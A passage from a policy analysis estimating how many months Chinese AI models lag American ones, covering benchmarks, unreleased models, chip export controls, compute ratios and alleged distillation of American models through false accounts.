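CAISI is part of the American government, and the results most damaging to Chinese models come from tests that aren't public. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but also gave an uncharitable reading, that American models do best on tests "that only the US government can run". The commenter added that a biased tester could tilt the results by overlooking faults in how some models were set up, and that a Chinese tester might well reach the opposite conclusion.

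Part of the reply is that CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Public tests have a worse problem, because developers choose which to report. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI's findings also don't always favor American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, and it put GLM-5.2 only four months behind in hacking.

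Better evidence comes from testers outside government. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 percent uses private questions or hidden answers, and the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome, the best models whose weights were already available scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on one test of command-line work, 67 percent, but on hard expert questions it scored 37 percent to Opus 5.5's 68.

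Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tasks at the same time, so secrecy doesn't explain all of the widening. A private company found the same pattern as CAISI using different tests, so deliberate bias is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though this won't persuade a sceptic who distrusts every Western tester.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags measure the time between public releases. If American developers wait longer than Chinese developers to release finished models, the internal lead is longer than the public one.

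Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it launched to selected partners on 7 April. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, in June. Anthropic's engineers therefore had that level of ability to work with about three and a half months before ordinary customers did.

The internal lead is the public lead plus the difference in how long American and Chinese companies hold finished models before release. If American companies hold theirs for three months and Chinese companies for one, the internal lead is two months longer than the public one. ChinaTalk adds two months, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. This is one author's guess, and he says so.

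It is easy to add too much to the American lead for unreleased models. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum exchange, opens with the claim that the gap is under two months, because Kimi K2.6 in April slightly outscored Opus 4.6 from February. The reply is that the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos by then. But Mythos was much better than Kimi K2.6, so its existence lengthens the forward-looking gap. Correcting the backward-looking gap would require knowing when Anthropic finished Opus 4.6.

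Chinese companies may also start holding their models longer before release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If Chinese companies began keeping their best work private, the American lead would look longer to outsiders than it was.

Which lead matters depends on the rule. A development delay eats into the internal lead, while a release delay mostly shortens the public one.

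### The figures for the autumn

Estimates from the late summer and autumn disagree less than the headlines from July. The lowest come from comparisons of open and closed models. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, calculated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data up to 1 September on how long a task each model can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates lasted, open models would take the lead within about a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. In October Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave researchers' estimates as three to six months.

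Later figures are higher. In November Alexander Barry reported for Epoch, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and matched the American frontier of six or seven months earlier. On 1 December 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Two days later ChinaTalk took Epoch's average of seven months and added its own two months for unreleased models. Ahmed (2026) thinks Chinese models may fall as far as nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*).

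American models had meanwhile improved again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-November. That is 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's score in October. This gap is a better measure of how far Chinese developers have to go than of how many months they are behind.

The wait for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos gives a rare check on the forecasts. In June Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, predicted one before the end of the year. In July scaling01 expected Moonshot or Z.ai to match Mythos in late December, nearly nine months after its launch, if each company kept to its own trend, or in March 2027 if progress followed the trend of the best Chinese models. On 1 December 80,000 Hours still expected the Chinese equivalent "within months", almost eight months after the launch and more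 than nine after Anthropic's staff got the model. Mythos was a single unusually good model, so the wait can't measure the lead in general, but it is evidence against the claim that the lead had vanished in July.

### Talent, electricity and data

In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert finds it off-putting that American companies can't seem to pull away despite their far greater resources. Many people infer that China must have some other advantage that will soon show in the models.

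Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this fear shapes the American debate more than any benchmark does. When she asked people in Washington how big a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulation, because China will always have more of some resource. Talent, electricity and data are the three that supposedly improve models, but she argues that none of them would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown.

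On talent, she cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and offer less computing power for experiments. But everyone in that group had moved by 2019, and this year's graduates may choose differently. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there. Qian's claim that talent flows only one way may therefore be out of date. Her conclusion still holds for a slowdown of a year or so, since new graduates take longer than that to change which country leads, but it is less safe for a rule meant to last a decade.

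China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that it generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Neither point settles much, because a data centre needs spare power nearby, regardless of who uses the rest. Her better argument is that power is useless without chips. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has asked why China can't run four or ten times as many weaker chips, given that its energy is practically free. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that China can't make enough of the weaker ones either. If that shortage ended, Qian's argument would no longer hold, and electricity could become a real advantage.

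The popular argument is weakest on data. China's government collects enormous amounts, but Chinese and American developers train on much the same Western internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and the big Chinese platforms keep their data to themselves. Raw text also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training will take only 7 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67 percent in early 2024. More than half now goes into later stages, which need specialised tasks and examples. Chinese developers still buy some of these.

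She might take records of what users do with a model more seriously than other kinds of data. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, with about 85 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 30 days. For the later stages of training, developers need records of sessions in which a model writes and repairs code. But other companies can host an open-weight model, and DeepSeek doesn't see the traffic that goes through them, so it may collect less data than the total suggests.

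If any of these advantages is large, Chinese models will eventually improve faster than American ones and the lag will shrink. That is a reason to keep measuring the lag, but not to subtract months from it now for advantages that haven't yet produced a better model.

### Three values for L

The main estimates in months are these.

| Source | What it compares | Date of data or estimate | Lag in months |
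|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | About 4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's method | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 on average |
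| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | November 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models | December 2026 | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | The same, with unreleased models | December 2026 | 9 |

A reasonable central value for L is seven months. It is Epoch's long-run average, it lies between CAISI's two overall results, and the December estimates are close to it. The low value is four, which fits the open-weight comparisons and the weeks after a strong Chinese release. A lower value would have to rely on user votes or on percentages that can't be converted to months. The high value is nine, if one accepts ChinaTalk's two extra months for models that American companies haven't released. Amodei's upper figure of twelve is possible, but none of the recent measurements supports it.

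All three values describe a world in which nobody has slowed down. In the LessWrong post *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a legislator needs to know what the gap would be during a slowdown. Some of what Chinese models can do comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and some comes from American chips and models. In the formula, c and e cover the American part.

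## Estimate how far chip limits hold Chinese developers back

America's leading developers can use about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone would put Chinese models about 13 months behind, as ChinaTalk reports. The actual lag is about seven months, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. Export controls cause only part of the compute gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they couldn't buy chips on the same scale even if Washington let them.

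### What the controls cover

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. American and Taiwanese rules also stop TSMC from making advanced chips for companies in mainland China, so Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

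Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's, though analysts disagree about how much worse. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Nvidia's leading chip did three times as many calculations per second as Huawei's, down from about ten times as many in 2018. David Feith's testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), put the difference at five to eight times and said it could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith wants tighter controls, and the two estimates compare different chips. But he points out that Huawei's newest chip, then three months old, still lagged one Nvidia released in 2022.

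Software makes it harder to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Developers have written code for Nvidia's CUDA since 2007, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sends its own engineers to big customers to help move their code. Many Chinese companies therefore save their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to run finished models.

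High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that supplies data to a processor quickly. Without memory this fast, the processor is idle much of the time. China can't make enough of it, and the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei made this year contain Chinese memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Processors seem to be less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of them a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips.

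Chipmaking machines are the hardest to replace. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the ones that print the finest circuits, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC has to use older machines, and in 2025 fewer than half of its chips reportedly worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's chips of the same generation. These controls have large gaps too. Feith says China still buys enormous amounts of other chipmaking equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from American companies' plants abroad. He thinks machines may matter more than chips in the long run, because a country that has them can make its own chips.

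### What China makes, owns and uses

"China's compute" can mean the chips Chinese companies make, the chips they own, or the computing power Chinese developers can use, including what they rent abroad. The American advantage is largest in chip manufacturing and smaller in the computing power developers can use.

The often-quoted figure of 50 to 1 is about manufacturing. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. This fits an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that Chinese production would reach only 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026, a ratio of between 50 and 100 to 1. Feith reports that IFP expected the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips on the American side and between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei. "American production" here must include chips made abroad, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

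ChinaTalk attributes the 16 to 1 figure to IFP and describes it as comparing the compute that the top American developers can use with what Chinese developers can use, including what they rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same number as a ratio between the two countries. The comparison between developers is the right one for judging L, because many American chips belong to companies that don't build frontier models.

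| What the ratio compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 43 to 111 times | IFP, from Feith |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | More than 25 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute owned in 2026 | More than 20 times | King |
| Compute that developers can use | About 16 times | IFP, from ChinaTalk |
| Compute located in each country since 2022 | About 7 times | Epoch AI |

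*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026), the source for the third row, projects that China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States. King estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could increase China's total by more than 60 percent. A 60 percent increase would raise 5 percent to 8 percent. The United States would then have about 12 times as much compute as China, which is close to IFP's estimate.

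The last row is much lower because it counts chips by where they are, and American companies own many that are in neither the United States nor China. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

All these ratios are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a number that it describes as accurate only to within a factor of ten, mostly because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent or smuggle. An error that large would matter less than it seems to, because the lead in months changes much less than the ratio does.

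### How American chips reach Chinese developers

80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese developers can get these chips by several routes, and the American or Chinese government has changed the rules for most of those routes during 2026.

One way for Chinese developers to get advanced chips is to buy them legally. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell them the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Commerce Department's rule followed on 13 January 2026, and sellers pay a 25 percent charge, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Each sale needs approval. Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by then, which the Institute for Progress says would provide about as much compute as OpenAI has. But Feith reports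 that none had arrived by April. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect the Chinese chip industry. Feith suggests that some buyers may also have been waiting for permission to buy better chips, or already getting them in other ways.

If Beijing changed its mind, H200 sales could greatly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sales would also hurt American developers, because the H200 uses the same scarce memory as Nvidia's newer B200. IFP calculates that if the memory supply couldn't grow, every 100,000 H200s for China would delay about 75,000 B200s.

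Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia sells the cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under the limits in the export rules.

Smuggling has supplied more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records suggest that some of these chips came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Enforcement seems to reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about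 80 percent.

Until this summer, some Chinese companies probably didn't need smugglers to get advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden rule that included the restrictions on chip sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and it didn't replace those restrictions. Feith says subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could then apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips. The Commerce Department stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Feith warns that a similar gap may still let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. TSMC previously made an estimated two million or more processors that reached Huawei through front companies.

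Renting is the largest way around the chip limits. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have been able to rent them in data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet to the 300 servers they had rented could have taken months. The Biden administration restricted remote access in its last days, and the Trump administration undid the restriction.

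It is unclear how open this route still is in December 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting compute to Chinese customers, after a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, Nvidia's largest partner in Southeast Asia. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Yet 80,000 Hours wrote on 1 December that American rules don't stop Chinese companies from renting, and ChinaTalk wrote on 3 December that the supply "could be getting cut off soon". The new rules have probably reduced renting without ending it, but one company's delays aren't enough evidence to estimate the size of the reduction.

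Huawei can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps around 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's sales will grow by at least 60 percent. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026) relies on that report but predicts that Huawei will have a 60 percent share of the Chinese market this year. Even that share could be a small amount of compute if Nvidia has left the market.

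Bills before Congress would close most of the remaining routes. Feith's testimony in June listed four that matter here:

- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented compute.
- The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to build in technical measures against smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines, and allow Washington to impose them on products that contain American technology.
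- The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip sales into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it licensed sensitive ones.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also from IFP, includes similar measures among its proposed preparations for a slowdown. It treats a longer lead as a way to gain time to manage the risks of AI that does its own research.

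### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

IFP's estimate rests on how models' abilities have grown with compute in the past. ChinaTalk gives only the start and end of the calculation, 16 times and 13 months, but these are enough to work out the rate. Sixteen is two doubled three times, so a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. Thirteen months divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. This rate is arithmetic from the published figures, and IFP may not have assumed that every doubling is worth the same. For other ratios, the formula is

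lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(R)

where R is the American compute divided by the Chinese compute, and log₂ counts the doublings. An eightfold advantage would be worth 9.75 months and a 32-fold advantage 16.25. So if Chinese developers had twice as much compute as IFP thinks, the estimate would fall by only a quarter. 80,000 Hours seems to use the same rate, since it compares distillation, which IFP credits with about half of the 13 months, to four times as many chips.

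A compute advantage can be expressed as a lead in time because a developer with fewer chips can usually reach the same level later. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and the follower buys more chips in the meantime. For each doubling of compute to equal a lead of 3.25 months, these two factors together would have to increase the follower's effective compute about 13-fold in a year.

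The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing ability falls much faster than people thought. If it falls 60-fold a year, as the post suggests it might, a 16-fold advantage would last only eight months. A reader of the post thinks 60 is too high and takes some of its data to mean a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall, which would make the advantage last ten to twelve months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* implies a longer period of 14 to 29 months, because it equates ten times the compute with one to two years. IFP's figure is plausible, but there is some support for anything from eight months to more than two years.

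With IFP's rate, a legislator can estimate what each supply route is worth to Chinese developers.

| Change | Effect on Chinese compute | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Renting ends, if it had added 60 percent | Divided by 1.6 | 2.2 months longer |
| Smuggled chips disappear, if they are a third of the total | Divided by 1.5 | 1.9 months longer |
| All American chips disappear, if they are two-thirds of the total | Divided by 3 | 5.2 months longer |
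| Nvidia sells China a chip close to its best, the B30A | Multiplied by about 8 | 9.6 months shorter |

The last row uses another estimate from the Institute for Progress. If no American chips reached China in 2026, legally or otherwise, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China that year. If Nvidia could sell the B30A freely, the United States would gain less than four times as much. These ratios are for new chips, so the lead would shrink by 9.6 months only if sales continued until the total stock had changed in the same proportion. President Trump has said that chips of this generation should not go to China. But one decision about chip sales could let Chinese developers gain more than the seven months by which they trail. Most of the frontier rules under discussion could not help them that much, even if the rules did not slow them at all.

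These months count towards e only if the restriction comes with the rule. If Congress ended renting as part of a deal on a frontier law, e might reach about two months, but not immediately, because the next few Chinese models would come from chips their developers had already used.

### What the conversion assumes

The conversion treats compute as equally useful to both sides. American companies use a large part of theirs to serve customers, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. If American developers could use only half as large a share of their compute for research as Chinese developers, their advantage in research compute would be eight to one, which converts to 9.75 months. Dozens of Chinese developers share the country's chips. If Beijing gave most of the chips to one developer, that company could come closer to the frontier while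 the national total stayed the same.

It also assumes that developers with few chips don't make up for it with better methods. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect them to discover more, since discoveries require experiments, which take compute. But they can copy what others discover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months. It also reports that several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to close the gap. However, the historical relation between compute and ability already includes some help from the leaders, so 13 months may understate how far behind a follower that couldn't copy would be.

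Finally, the rate comes from a period when people did most of the research. Automated researchers also run on chips, so each doubling of compute might make a bigger difference as AI does more of the work. The same rate is a starting point for estimating how far a cap on American compute would hold American developers back, though the same doubts apply.

### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Critics say that export controls have taught China to do without American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the 2022 ban ended Chinese researchers' trust in the supply of American chips and pushed them towards efficient designs and open collaboration. In testimony for a House committee on China, Kyle Chan describes how DeepSeek reduced the computation its models need to relate each word to the others in a long text, and how Z.ai adopted the method. Moonshot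 found another way to handle texts of up to a million tokens with far less compute and memory.

A published method for using chips more efficiently also helps American developers. If it makes every chip twice as useful, a company with 16 times as many chips as its rival still has 16 times the effective compute. Such methods can reduce the lead only if Chinese developers keep them to themselves, or if they work better on small amounts of compute. Chinese developers have mostly published their methods. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, calls it an open question whether they publish by choice or because they lack chips.

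The argument about chipmaking is harder to dismiss, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions, so it didn't need them to pursue self-reliance. Beijing supported his case when it discouraged purchases of H200s that China could have had. That decision also suggests that the controls aren't the only thing limiting China's compute. The dispute matters little for the next two or three years, given Huawei's share of output. Over a decade, however, a Chinese industry that had learned to make its own memory and chipmaking machines would undo most of what the controls achieve.

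Another objection is that DeepSeek built a model to rival the best American ones in January 2025 despite the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls can slow a whole industry more easily than they can stop one training run. DeepSeek also had an unusually large supply of chips. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, its parent company had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, before the controls began, and only four other Chinese companies had as many.

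RAND's answer is correct about the industry as a whole but less reassuring about L, which depends on the single best Chinese model. One developer can train a strong model on stockpiled chips or a large rented cluster while other Chinese companies lack compute for experiments and for serving customers. That shortage slows later models, so a single strong Chinese release is weak evidence that controls have failed.

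The controls are undependable mainly because governments can trade them away. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied the president personally and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion, and in July the administration allowed the sales again. In December it approved sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. It also shelved a rule against buying through subsidiaries after Beijing threatened to retaliate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that in January the government reopened H200 sales while Congress grew more interested in restricting cloud access, and called this "mixed signals".

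A frontier rule may last longer than the chip policy meant to offset it. Suppose a legislator accepts a rule that delays development by two months because a ban on renting chips to Chinese developers should delay them as much. If the Commerce Department lifts the ban a year later, the rule's delay remains, but the offsetting delay to Chinese developers gradually disappears. Putting the rule and the ban in the same statute would make that harder, since the department couldn't then lift the ban without Congress.

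## Estimate how much Chinese progress depends on American models

An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they rely on new American models. Based on compute alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones, but they are about seven months behind. If Chinese developers make up the difference by learning from American models, a delay in the United States would leave them with less to learn from, and the knock-on delay, c, would be large. If they make it up through their own research, c would be near zero, and every month that a rule delays American developers would shorten the American lead by about a month.

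Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison assumes that Chinese developers couldn't progress without American models, which is disputed.

### The forms of drafting

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation originally meant training one model to reproduce the probabilities that another assigns to each possible output. Today developers usually train only on the other model's written answers. American companies now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. The answers are valuable because a developer that trains on the successful attempts can skip much of this search.

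Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* acknowledges that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to companies distilling a competitor's model without permission, usually through false accounts. CNAS (2026) points out that a developer that does this can also pick the skills it wants by choosing what to ask and how often.

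Chinese developers can also use American models as research assistants. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study model designs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Such help will matter more as AI does more of the research.

Followers save money on ideas too, because they don't pay for the leader's failed experiments. They learn from published research and from gossip, and sometimes knowing that a product is possible is enough. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

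Training data and practice tasks also get cheaper. American companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and sellers often offer them more widely some months later. ChinaTalk imagines two identical companies, one of which waits a few months, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else.

Finally, spies can steal research secrets or a model's parameters. A stolen copy of the best American model would remove the public lead at once, regardless of the rules. The estimates below exclude such theft.

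### Where the 6.5 months come from

IFP estimates that unauthorised distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which a lack of compute would be expected to set Chinese developers back. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated this estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Hindustan Times describes an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. To convert such a result into months, an analyst has to estimate how much more compute the small model would have needed to improve as much without the larger model's examples.

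At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the rate implied by IFP's own figures, the gain is easy to convert:

6.5 ÷ 3.25 = 2 doublings, and 2 × 2 = 4

Distillation therefore helps Chinese developers about as much as quadrupling their compute would, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes it. It reduces a 16-fold American compute advantage to an effective fourfold one, which corresponds to a lead of 6.5 months. That is close to the lag that Epoch AI observes.

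The match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 13-month lag predicted from the shortage of compute could plausibly be anything from eight months to more than 24, so subtracting the seven-month lag leaves between one month and more than 17 for everything that helps Chinese developers keep up. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it, and estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. But ChinaTalk also thinks the true lead is nine months counting unreleased models, and adding 6.5 months to that gives 15.5, which is more than the predicted 13.

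The experiments also differ greatly from a Chinese developer copying an American frontier model. DeepSeek was copying its own model, whose reasoning it could read in full, into a much smaller one, and the reported gain is on mathematics. A developer copying Claude sees less of the reasoning and is trying to build a frontier model that can write software for hours. ChinaTalk calls the evidence useful but scarce, and says other estimates are roughly similar but vary a good deal.

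Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. The article puts the gap at three to six months, so by his estimate distillation is worth slightly less than that. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The 12-month figure is not far from IFP's, but it includes the effect of stopping chip-control evasion, and Anthropic would profit from both policies.

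### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It counts exchanges, meaning requests to Claude and the replies.

| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million, about 13 million of them MiniMax's | Up to February |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June |
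| September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, says the February total came through about 24,000 false accounts. The June figure comes from a letter to two senators, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The June figure covers some of the same weeks as Alibaba's September figure, so adding the two could count some activity twice.

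MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, and Alibaba on software engineering and other long tasks. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in this kind of work. One would expect this if distillation helps, but Chinese developers may just have worked hardest on the same skills themselves.

The totals measure how much Chinese companies used Claude, not how much they learned from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as theirs. Moonshot did this with about 300,000 requests in ten days. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) says Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told the customers. Such requests serve customers and could also provide training data.

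Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise the problem, since it competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal. OpenAI and Google have similar interests and have published similar accusations. When Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about distillation, her references included documents from all three companies. Outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts, because the companies hold the records.

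The American government has backed the accusations. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including all those in the table, and accused them of copying GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026) quotes their conclusion that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies may have their own intelligence, which would make this more than a repetition of the American companies' claims. But the evidence they cite is that the Chinese companies took billions of tokens since late 2024, and we can't tell from that figure how much slower Chinese developers would have been without distillation.

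Some evidence of copying doesn't depend on account records. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and their output occasionally names them as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests copying, but the web is full of text that American chatbots wrote, and training on that text could have the same effect without any organised copying.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, in its September report. A memo from Fudan University (2026) describes the dispute as an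 attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. China's government rejects the claims and has threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Tian is right that the technique is common. The same article cites a South China Morning Post report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. But in his answer he neither addresses the false accounts nor denies that copying helps.

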